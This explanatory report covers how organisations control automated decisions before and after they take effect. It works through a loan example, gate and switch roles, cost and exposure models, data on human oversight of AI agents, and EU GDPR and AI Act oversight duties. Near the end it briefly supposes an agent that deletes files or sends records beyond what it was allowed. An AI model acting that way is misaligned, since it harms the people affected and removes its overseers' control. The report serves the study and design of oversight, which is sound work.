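# Controlling Automated Decisions in Organisations Before and After They Are Made

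## What automated decisions are and when an organisation can control them

An automated decision is a choice about a person, a payment, an order or an action that software makes, or settles in practice, on an organisation's behalf. Banks use such decisions to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set prices, employers to sift job applicants, and welfare agencies to start or stop benefits. The software need not use artificial intelligence (AI). In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes both programs that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data. A newer case is AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with tools such as email, databases or payment systems, so one instruction from a person can lead to many small decisions.

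A decision takes effect when it changes something outside the system, such as when money leaves an account, a benefit stops or a file disappears. Proactive control shapes, limits or checks decisions before they take effect. Retrospective control responds to what past decisions have shown, by correcting them or by changing or stopping the system that made them.

### One loan application, from objective to letter

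The following case is invented, but its steps come from two real descriptions. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for boards and managers, outlines a loan system that learns from customers' past transactions. An examination manual from the FDIC (2024), the US agency that insures bank deposits, explains credit scoring in a chapter dated March 2007.

Managers first tell a development team what the bank wants from its lending, such as the highest long-term profit on small personal loans. The developers collect past accounts and sort them into good and bad. For ordinary borrowers, lenders often count an account as bad if payments are 90 days or more overdue, among other signs. This is a proxy, something the bank measures in place of what it cares about, which is whether the loan made money. According to the FDIC, the sample normally includes at least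 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the developers have to make assumptions. They keep the few characteristics that best predict repayment, out of what may be hundreds, and use a statistical method to work out how much each should count. The resulting model uses a new applicant's data to estimate the probability of repayment.

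Anyone who makes one of these choices can change the outcome for someone who has not yet applied. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators similarly describe model development as more than a technical exercise because the developer's judgement affects the design, inputs, assumptions and method. Validation provides another chance to change the outcome, because someone independent of the design tests the model, often on accounts that the developers held back, and can return it for more work. The regulators expect validation before first use in most cases, with tighter limits or closer monitoring where a bank cannot wait.

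The model outputs only a number, so managers turn it into a decision by choosing a cut-off, the lowest repayment probability at which the bank will lend. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $400 and a defaulted one costs it $4,600. At a repayment probability of *p*, the bank expects to make 400*p* − 4,600(1 − *p*) dollars, so it breaks even when *p* is 4,600 ÷ 5,000, or 92%. It would expect to lose $200 on an applicant with an estimated 88% chance of repaying, so it rejects the application. Suppose managers also count $300 of later business from every customer who repays. The break-even point drops to 4,600 ÷ 5,300, about 87%, and the same applicant with the same data gets the loan. In practice, the trade-off is less neat. According to the FDIC, banks weigh the revenue from a higher approval rate against the extra bad debt and the marketing and service costs, and they move the cut-off later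 to keep losses near a target.

In this example, the bank keeps its cut-off at 92%. After the applicant fills in the form, the applicant or a clerk can still correct a wrong income figure before the model runs. The model returns 88%. Some banks send cases within a band around the cut-off to a loan officer. Here the band runs from 90% to 94%, so this application falls outside it. Staff may also be able to override the system by refusing someone above the cut-off (a high-side override) or lending to someone below it (a low-side override), and some lenders give refusals a second review. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's policies, and that inconsistent ones may lead to unlawful discrimination.

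Nobody overrides the 88%. The system writes a refusal letter and queues it for the evening post, where staff could still pull it out. After the post leaves, the bank can reopen the application if the applicant complains, and it can move the cut-off or rebuild the model for later applicants. But it cannot undo the refusal the applicant has already received, or any loan they may have taken elsewhere on worse terms.

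Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which are easily confused. In the loan case, the 88% is a prediction and posting the letter is the execution. The step between them is a decision if the letter follows automatically, and a recommendation if an officer has to agree first.

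That line can be hard to draw when the officer nearly always agrees. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered whether a credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA for use by other companies was itself a decision, or whether only the lender's refusal was. According to the order as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, producing the score is itself automated decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) traces this reasoning to the German court's description of the facts, in which an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

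The ruling narrows a gap that Wagner had identified in rules for purely automated decisions, which do not apply when people merely rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation". EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force, where officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but often followed a risk tool's output. EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as though it operated alone when staff rely on it this heavily. The definition of an automated decision includes the words "or settles in practice" to cover such cases.

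### How authority moves when software replaces front-line staff

In a bank without automated lending, authority passes from one group of people to the next. According to Caetano and colleagues, the board sets the strategy, management turns it into objectives, rules and procedures, and front-line staff apply the rules to customers, using discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover the case.

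Companies commonly guard this chain with "three lines of defence". The first line is the business itself, which serves customers and manages the resulting risks. The second is a separate risk and compliance function, which advises on the rules and checks that staff follow them and use discretion reasonably. The third is internal audit, which reports directly to the board and independently assesses whether management's objectives and rules match the board's directions.

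Automation replaces the front-line team with developers and the systems they build. Managers still set objectives, but developers now encode them, and the system derives detailed rules from data and applies them to customers. At the bank, the rule for refusing an applicant came from the training data, the definition of "bad" and the cut-off; no manager wrote it. Objectives therefore have to be far more exact than when experienced loan officers interpreted them with common sense, and any gaps affect customers directly.

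Monitoring also changes, because an auditor could ask a loan officer why an applicant failed, but a model may leave no record of reasons that the auditor can follow. Caetano and colleagues write that an AI system removes all discretion from dealings with customers. This fits the applicant at 88% but is an overstatement for a bank with a referral band or an override procedure, which has deliberately kept some discretion and chosen which customers receive it.

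The three lines still have duties under this arrangement. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, for example, internal audit judges whether a bank's practices for managing models are rigorous and effective, rather than repeating the validation of a model. It is harder to establish who answers for the refusal when one person set the objective, another built the model and a third picked the cut-off. An organisation needs a decision owner, a named person who is answerable for what a system decides and has the power to change or stop it.

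### What counts as "before"

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies controls by whether someone can intervene before the individual output takes effect. This is a better test than how soon someone checks the output. A clerk who checks refusal letters eight hours after the model ran is exercising proactive control if the letters are still in the queue. A trader who spots a bad order half a second after the exchange has filled it can only respond to it. The EDPS also treats the period before the output takes effect as the critical window for human oversight.

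Baum and Laux then ask what role the person plays in producing the decision. A human is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce an effective decision without a human contribution, a role they compare to a gate. A human is "on the loop" when the system produces decisions by default and a person outside the process can prevent, change or override them, which they compare to a switch.

Gates and switches differ in what happens if the person does nothing. The loan officer who handles applications between 90% and 94% is a gate, because an application does not proceed without the officer's answer. The member of staff who may pull letters from the queue is a switch, because the letters go out at six o'clock unless that person removes them. An approval and a veto window can look almost identical on a screen. A well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) places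 them one step apart, at levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a set time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those two levels, which a scale of increasing automation makes easy to miss.

A gate often protects people no better than a switch. A person who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop by definition but contributes no judgement. Baum and Laux hold that a switch may protect people better if the person operating it has the preparation, information and authority to use it. Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on the process, so the same loan officer can be a gate for applications in the band and a switch for the rest.

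Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of oversight for people on the loop. In the synchronous mode, a person watches the system operate and can step in before a decision takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, a person periodically reviews logs or samples of decisions that have already taken effect, and can correct only the system's future behaviour. In the anticipatory mode, a person shapes what the system can decide by setting constraints, permissions or parameters before it runs. Only the synchronous mode lets someone on the loop change an individual decision. The anticipatory mode applies to whole classes of decisions. To separate it from ordinary design, Baum and Laux require that it target a live process in a particular setting and that people can inspect the results and revise the constraints. A cut-off meets that condition if managers review it every quarter, but not if a vendor fixed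 it permanently in the code.

Approvals, synchronous intervention and anticipatory constraints are therefore all proactive, and asynchronous review is retrospective. Other writers draw these distinctions differently. *Humanwashing (2026)* notes that "on the loop" usually means only that a human could intervene without having to, and argues that such labels reveal little about actual control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation and use "oversight" for later review and for governance, so most retrospective control would be oversight in their terms. They also show how much such labels depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as one system with a person in the loop, or as an automated line under outside oversight.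 For the loan, at least, classing controls as before or after the letter leaves the bank avoids this dispute.

### The supervisor's five functions

Engineers faced these questions in power stations, aircraft and industrial robots well before lenders used machine learning. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes supervising an automated process as a cycle of five steps. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, instructs the computer, monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the experience to plan better. Later writers usually call the second step "teach", as in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which applies the cycle to developers who supervise AI coding agents.

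The steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Adjusting during monitoring takes little or no time, going from intervening back to giving new instructions takes longer, and going from learning back to planning takes longest. At the bank, planning means setting the objective and the cut-off, and teaching means training and configuring the model. Monitoring means watching approval rates and defaults, and intervening means overriding a decision or halting the model. Learning leads to a new cut-off or model, perhaps a year later, once enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted.

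AI agents make intervention, the middle stage of this cycle, harder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts a research leader's email, drafts replies and books meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves every message, the agent saves her little work. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may learn of a breach of confidence after it has happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision has to shift towards planning and teaching before the agent acts and learning afterwards. The leader can still intervene, because she also specifies in advance when the agent must hand a matter back to her. This is a philosophical argument about what good supervision requires, and it leaves open how reliably a given agent will follow such instructions.

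US bank regulators have not yet settled what they expect of banks that use generative or agentic AI. Their April 2026 guidance excludes both, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the agencies that issued it, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use them.

### Where the common tools sit

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reduces human oversight to two basic processes, monitoring and intervention. People learn what a system is doing through monitoring and influence it through intervention. Many tools provide only one of these. A metric is a number that an organisation regularly calculates from a system's decisions or their results, such as the daily approval rate, and a dashboard displays metrics. Neither changes a decision until a person or an automatic rule acts on it.

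People set limits in advance to intervene in decisions. A hard block is an automatic limit that the person or system making the decision cannot override, such as a $20,000 ceiling on any loan. A soft block is a warning that the person making the decision can override. The catch rate of any check before a decision takes effect, human or automatic, is the share of wrong or harmful decisions that it detects.

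| Tool | When it operates | What it can change | Place in Baum and Laux's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | At each decision, under a rule from before the run | Every decision within its scope | Anticipatory, if people can revise the rule |
| Approval | Between the software's proposal and its effect | One decision | Gate |
| Veto window | Between the decision and its effect | One decision | Switch, synchronous |
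| Metrics and dashboards | During operation, mostly on decisions already in effect | Nothing without a further step | Information for a person on the loop |
| Periodic review of logs | After decisions take effect | Later decisions | Switch, asynchronous |
| Kill switch | During operation | Pending and future decisions | Switch |

A kill switch, a means of halting all or part of an automated system while it is running, is a control both before and after decisions are made. Suppose the bank decides 200 applications a day and posts its letters each evening. On Monday morning, a faulty data feed starts supplying the model with monthly incomes instead of annual ones, and approvals fall sharply. An analyst notices at noon on Thursday, and the decision owner halts the system at once. The detection delay, the time from the start of a fault until a person or an automatic alarm recognises it, is about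 three and a half days.

By then the system has decided about 700 applications on wrong incomes, and the 600 letters from Monday to Wednesday have gone out. For those applicants the halt is purely retrospective, because their refusals were the evidence that led to it and it does not repair them. Exposure is the harm that accumulates from when a fault begins until the system stops, and here it falls on those applicants whom the bank wrongly refused. The halt is preventive for Thursday afternoon's applicants and everyone after them.

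The system has already decided the 100 applications from Thursday morning, but their letters are still in the queue. The halt can protect these applicants too if it also stops the evening post. If it stopped only the scoring model, all 100 letters would go out at six o'clock.

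## Choosing between control beforehand and review afterwards

The bank in the loan example could withdraw a refusal until the evening post left. Many automated decisions take effect immediately, and few organisations can afford to have people check every one. They therefore have to decide which decisions justify the cost of a check beforehand and which can be left for later review. The answer depends more on the type of decision than on the system, since the same banking software may send payment reminders, refund small fees and close accounts that it links to fraud.

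### Five questions about each type of decision

| Question | Answer that favours control beforehand | Answer that favours review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the decision? | No, or only in part, as when money goes to a fraudster | Yes, and cheaply, as when a shop charges a fee twice |
| How soon does an error show? | After months or never, as when a lender refuses a good borrower | Within hours, as when a customer's card stops working |
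| How many decisions follow meanwhile? | Thousands, as in online pricing | A handful, as in large business loans |
| Can anyone foresee the errors? | Yes, such as a payment far above the usual amount | No, as when customers use a new service in unexpected ways |
| Who bears the harm? | Outsiders, who may be unable to complain | The organisation, which has its own reasons to correct it |

Most decisions are only partly reversible. A bank that closes an account by mistake can reopen it within minutes, but it cannot give back a flat that the customer lost because the rent payment failed. The organisation needs to estimate how much of the harm a correction would remove, which is often less than the ease of reversing the decision suggests.

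Errors can also stay hidden. A bank, for example, never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Lex Reformatica* (Katyal, 2022) discusses a US lawsuit over Facebook letting advertisers exclude racial groups from seeing housing advertisements. People who never saw an advertisement had little reason to suspect they had been excluded. The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI ran for six years before the state stopped using it, according to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024).

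A check made before a decision can find only the faults that someone has thought to look for. Some faults, such as unfairness between groups, may not appear in any single decision. Finding them takes what *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks. Each refusal may look reasonable to the officer who reads it, even when several thousand together show that one group fares worse. Unless tests on old cases reveal the pattern before release, reviewers have to wait until there are enough decisions to show it.

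The answers can conflict. The hardest case is an irreversible decision whose errors are impossible to foresee and slow to appear. Neither control beforehand nor review afterwards works well in that case, and the organisation may do better to automate only a few such decisions at first, or to leave them to people.

### A simple cost model

Some of these answers can go into a rough calculation. Let *p* be the error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong, and *h* the harm from one wrong decision. A prior check has a catch rate *q* and costs *c* per decision. It also stops some correct decisions by mistake, so let *b* be the share of correct decisions that it blocks and *d* the cost of each wrongful block. Per decision, the check is worth:

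*q·p·h* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*·b·d*

The first term is the average harm that the check prevents, and the last is the cost of its false alarms. Later review has its own catch rate *s* and cost *c′*, and it can undo only a share *r* of the harm. It is worth:

*s·r·p·h* − *c′*

In one invented case, a bank's software closes accounts that it links to fraud. A wrongful closure does £2,000 of harm, and later correction can undo 30% of it. In a second invented case, a retailer's software decides on small refunds. A mistake does £50 of harm, and staff can put all of it right. In both cases, 1% of decisions are wrong. A prior check catches 80% of the errors, a later review catches 90%, and each costs £3. The prior check also wrongly blocks 2% of correct decisions, and each wrongful block costs £20.

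| | Account closure | Small refund |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that a prior check prevents | £16.00 | £0.40 |
| Value of the prior check after costs | £12.60 | −£3.00 |
| Harm that later review undoes | £5.40 | £0.45 |
| Value of later review after costs | £2.40 | −£2.55 |

For account closures, checking beforehand is clearly better, even if the figures are somewhat off. Reviewing afterwards would be better only if the bank could undo more than about 87% of the harm, or if the prior check caught fewer than about 29% of errors. The catch rate is more doubtful than the other figures because people who check automated decisions often miss errors, and an organisation has to measure how many. At a catch rate of 10%, the prior check loses £1.40 per decision.

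If the bank uses both controls and the prior check catches 80% of the wrongful closures, a full later review can find only the remaining 20%. The review then costs £3 per decision and undoes about £1.08 of harm. The bank would do better to review a sample, mainly to learn what the prior check misses.

Checking every refund loses money, whether the check comes before or after the decision. A retailer with 10,000 refunds a week would spend £30,000 reviewing them all, to deal with errors that cost a total of £5,000. Reviewing 200 at random costs £600. That corrects hardly any individual refunds, but it shows whether the error rate is still near 1%. Reviewing every refund afterwards becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 6.7%, when a sample of 200 would contain about 13 errors instead of the usual two. The retailer can also review the refunds that customers complain about, which is worth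 £6 each if one complaint in five is justified. However, complaints mostly reveal refunds that were too small, since few customers complain about receiving too much.

The harm in these formulas has to include harm to other people. Suppose £100 of the harm from a wrongful closure falls on the bank, in lost business and staff time, and the other £1,900 falls on the customer. If the bank counts only its own £100, the prior check appears to lose £2.60 per decision, and a manager who follows the arithmetic will abolish it.

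### When one fault repeats the same error

The cost model treats errors as independent of one another, but software applies a faulty rule to every case that meets its conditions. An error rate that averages 1% over a year may therefore come mostly from one very bad week.

This also makes it hard to assume a fixed catch rate. A checker who catches 80% of errors on average may catch nearly every example of some faults and none of another. In the loan example, a clerk who checked each refusal against the faulty income figures would have agreed with nearly all of them. But a clerk who recognised the fault in the first ten cases could have had the system stopped and protected all later applicants, a benefit the formula leaves out.

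For repeated errors, the useful quantity is exposure:

exposure = decisions per hour × added error rate × harm per wrong decision × hours until stopped

The added error rate is how much the fault raises the error rate above its usual level. The hours include the time taken to detect the fault, which an organisation can estimate from its alarms and review schedule, and the time staff then need to stop the system.

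Suppose the refund system decides 60 refunds an hour, day and night, and a software update makes it pay one in five of them twice. The duplicate payments add up to 60 × 0.2 × £50, or £600 an hour. If the retailer relies on a weekly sample, the fault may run for 168 hours and cost £100,800. If an alarm gets the system stopped within two hours, the cost is at most £1,200. An alarm may well be justified, therefore, even though the refunds are too small to justify individual checks.

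The assumption that staff can undo all the harm is also weaker at this scale. One phone call may recover a duplicate payment of £50, but after a week there are 2,016 duplicate payments, and some of the customers will have spent the money or closed their accounts.

Exposure can be high even when volume is low. If the bank closes only five accounts an hour and a fault adds ten percentage points to the error rate, exposure grows by £1,000 an hour, faster than for the refunds. A prior check helps here if it can detect the fault. The bank can also cap the number of closures per hour, which limits exposure even to faults nobody anticipated.

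### The case for learning from errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic argument against relying on prevention in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and money and attention used to guard against those that never occur are unavailable for responding to one that does. A rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it safe also prevents people from learning what is safe, since much of that knowledge comes from small trials that go wrong.

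Wildavsky saw a place for anticipation where people can predict a danger with some confidence and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he favoured relying more on resilience. This reasoning supports a fixed limit on automated payments, because the danger of an oversized payment is familiar and the remedy is simple. It gives much less support to a long approval form meant to cover every way a new system might fail.

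Trial and error, however, works only when errors are small and visible, and whoever makes them can learn from them. Automated decisions often fail to meet these conditions. When a bank wrongly closes an account, the bank learns from the mistake, but the customer suffers most of the harm.

The best recent evidence for later intervention comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company studied how people use its AI model Claude as an agent. It analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through its public programming interface, as well as sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off.

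People with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with automatic approval of everything, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs redirecting. On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

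Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 11% of its stops, it was asking for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

The company argues from these findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says what matters is whether a person can monitor and intervene. The cost model supports the same conclusion for most agent actions, since a £3 check on each one is a waste when the harm is small and easy to undo. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls as irreversible.

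But the study measures what users do, and has little evidence on whether their actions prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons may or may not notice a harmful action in time. The closest measure of results comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models or a better product could explain both changes.

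The setting is also unusually favourable to oversight. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on the public interface and almost all use of Claude Code, and programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that oversight may develop differently where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it, as it may in law, medicine or finance. Claude did the classifying, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also sells the agents whose approval rules it discusses, which does not make its numbers wrong, but its policy conclusion goes further than they support.

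### The case for acting early

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a dilemma that makes it risky to wait for evidence before controlling a technology. Early on, people can change the technology easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

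The same thing can happen within a single organisation. A bank can switch off a lending system in the system's first month and send the applications back to loan officers. Three years later, the officers have gone, the branches have closed their lending desks and other systems use the system's score as an input. If an analyst then proves that the score is unfair, the bank can still switch the system off, but doing so would stop all lending.

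Katyal describes the law of the internet in similar terms. Early scholars feared that regulation would smother innovation, and Katyal argues that the decades of light regulation that followed harmed privacy and equality. Katyal therefore prefers remedies before the event to remedies after it, which is one of the essay's five principles for reform. Collingridge concluded instead that, because forecasts are unreliable, decision-makers should choose options that they can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. This partly agrees with Wildavsky, but it requires the organisation to prepare at the start. Later review is only possible if someone has kept records, retained staff who can still do the job by hand, and provided a way to switch off one system without stopping the rest.

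In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches as legal tools. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying encourages care. Under regulation, the state sets safety requirements in advance. Shavell argued that liability works better where the people running an activity know its risks better than a regulator does, and that it is cheaper to administer because most of its costs arise only when harm occurs. He thought regulation works better where those responsible could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or might never be sued because the harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace. He expected the best arrangement to combine the two.

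Much of this also applies to control inside an organisation. A lending team usually understands its system better than a head-office committee does, which is a reason to let the team act and then judge it by results. But the manager who raises this year's approvals may have left before the defaults arrive, and a refused applicant may never learn that a faulty data feed caused the refusal. When decision-makers escape the consequences of their choices, judging them by results will not make them careful, so the organisation needs rules or checks that apply in advance.

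The case for prior control is strongest when an AI agent's action is irreversible. If a correction can undo none of the harm, *r* is zero and later review is worth −*c′*, however good the reviewer is. Review may improve the agent's next action, but it does not help the person whose medical record the agent has already sent to a stranger. Monitoring helps only if the person watching can step in before the action takes effect, and an agent can send a message faster than anyone can read it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

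Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is for single tool calls, and agents make many of them, so this problem remains. If irreversible actions were spread randomly across calls, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one such action. But these actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, which makes those jobs riskier than average.

The low figure makes selective approval affordable. Out of 1,000 typical actions, about eight would need a person's consent. At £3 per approval, that costs £24, compared with £3,000 for approving everything. Selective approval is compatible with Anthropic's objection to approving every action, and it covers the actions for which later review is useless.

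The weak point of requiring approval for irreversible actions is that somebody has to identify them in advance. This is easy for sending an email, but harder when an agent takes several harmless-looking steps that together do lasting damage. Anthropic's data from the public interface cannot show how common that is, because the company could analyse those actions only one at a time. The agent should not decide which of its own actions need approval, either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls for restricting an agent's access rights outside the AI model that generates its actions. An agent without permission to delete files then cannot delete them, even if it concludes that it needs to.

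### What EU law requires before and after a decision

EU law removes part of this choice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It gives people the right not to be subject to them, but Levitina explains that it works as a general ban, so a human has to review the case before the decision becomes final. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions of this kind in three cases: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person has given explicit consent, or when EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can afterwards demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

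A prior review takes a decision out of Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider information beyond the system's output. Closing a person's only bank account would very probably fall under the article, and a £50 refund probably would not. An organisation cannot avoid its duty under the article by calculating that a check costs more than it saves.

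The SCHUFA judgment extended the duty to companies earlier in the process by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The court reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the lender often cannot explain a score that another company calculated. A scoring agency therefore cannot assume that human review is entirely its customers' responsibility.

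The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for recruitment or credit assessment (Annex III) and those in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is mostly a duty to provide a switch. The article requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

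Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's summary of *Article 26* lists competent human oversight, monitoring, keeping logs for at least six months and informing people subject to AI-assisted decisions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, if using the system as instructed may still create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must report the risk and suspend use. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces the wording, under which the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this should let providers learn from experience and take corrective action in good time.

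Most of these duties do not apply yet. Articles 14 and 26 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

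| Rule | Before a decision takes effect | After it takes effect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful human review, unless an exception applies | Human intervention and a chance to contest, on request | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design for oversight; two people confirm biometric matches | Ability to reverse outputs and halt the system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
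| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers; use according to instructions | Monitoring, logs, reports and suspension | The same dates as Article 14 |
| AI Act, Article 72 | A monitoring plan | Collection and analysis of performance data | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the postponement does not include it, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. That date probably changes little in practice before December 2027, because the article concerns only high-risk systems and the European Union has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

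The Act has no separate category for AI agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it is used in, its effects on the outside world and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs and drafts rejections is high-risk and also raises questions under Article 22, while one that processes invoices mainly has to comply with data protection rules unless it judges creditworthiness. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes untraceably during use cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They wrote in April 2026, and the postponement has since become law, giving developers of such agents until at least December 2027 to solve the problem.

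The AI Act partly exempts systems already in use. If a private bank puts a credit-scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exemption and already applies to the bank's scores.

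## Setting the goal, the rules and the limits before the system runs

Whatever mix of prior checks and later review an organisation chooses, it first has to write down what the system is for and what it may do. It has to settle the purpose before the limits. A retailer, for example, cannot set a sensible limit on automatic refunds until it knows what it wants the refund system to achieve.

### Listing the decisions and finding an owner

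The first step is to list each type of decision that software makes or influences separately, even where one program makes several types. Decisions that a person makes with the software's help belong on the list too. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that assist an officer at any point, even if the officer makes the final decision. An employer that lists only fully automatic rejections will miss those that a recruiter approves without reading. These also count as automated in the UK, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners.

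Each entry then needs a decision owner. Caetano and colleagues would normally choose the person with the power to delegate the decision to software, usually the manager who would otherwise have given the task to a team. Managers may feel unqualified to answer for a model, and developers for a business they barely know. The guide cites two lending cases from Australia's royal commission on banking, in which errors in automated systems affected customers for a long time and no accountable person noticed or did enough about them. Buying the system from a vendor does not remove the need for an owner, since customers will still hold the organisation responsible.

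The owner first decides whether to automate at all. Caetano and colleagues consider it critical that the organisation can measure how well the system meets its goal, define what the system must not do, and detect unintended side effects. They advise caution if circumstances change suddenly, if people will need an explanation, or if the question is really about cause and effect.

A system from the mid-1990s predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. It rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors recognised that fewer of these patients died because hospitals had always admitted them immediately and watched them closely. The model predicted outcomes under existing care, but hospitals needed to know what would happen if they sent patients home.

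The owner also has to ask whether the law allows software to make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments, requires them to consult their lawyers from the concept stage.

### Turning an instruction into an objective

Suppose a retail director asks for a system to "cut refund fraud without annoying good customers". The finance team defines good customers as those who spend a lot, and assumes that annoyed customers complain. Its system refuses any claim with an estimated fraud probability above 25%, unless the customer spends more than £1,000 a year. The customer service team thinks a good customer is anyone telling the truth, so its system ignores spending and refuses only claims with an estimated fraud probability above 90%.

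| Claim | Finance team's version | Customer service team's version |
|---|---|---|
| A new customer reports a missing £45 parcel; estimated fraud probability 30% | Refuse | Pay |
| A customer who spends £4,000 a year reports a ninth missing parcel, worth £140; estimated fraud probability 95% | Pay | Refuse |

Both versions follow the director's instruction. The finance team's version might even reduce complaints, because new customers may simply shop elsewhere after a refusal.

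Spending is a poor proxy for honesty, and poor proxies can do serious harm. Caetano and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that selected patients for a special care programme by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients. The algorithm therefore selected them less often.

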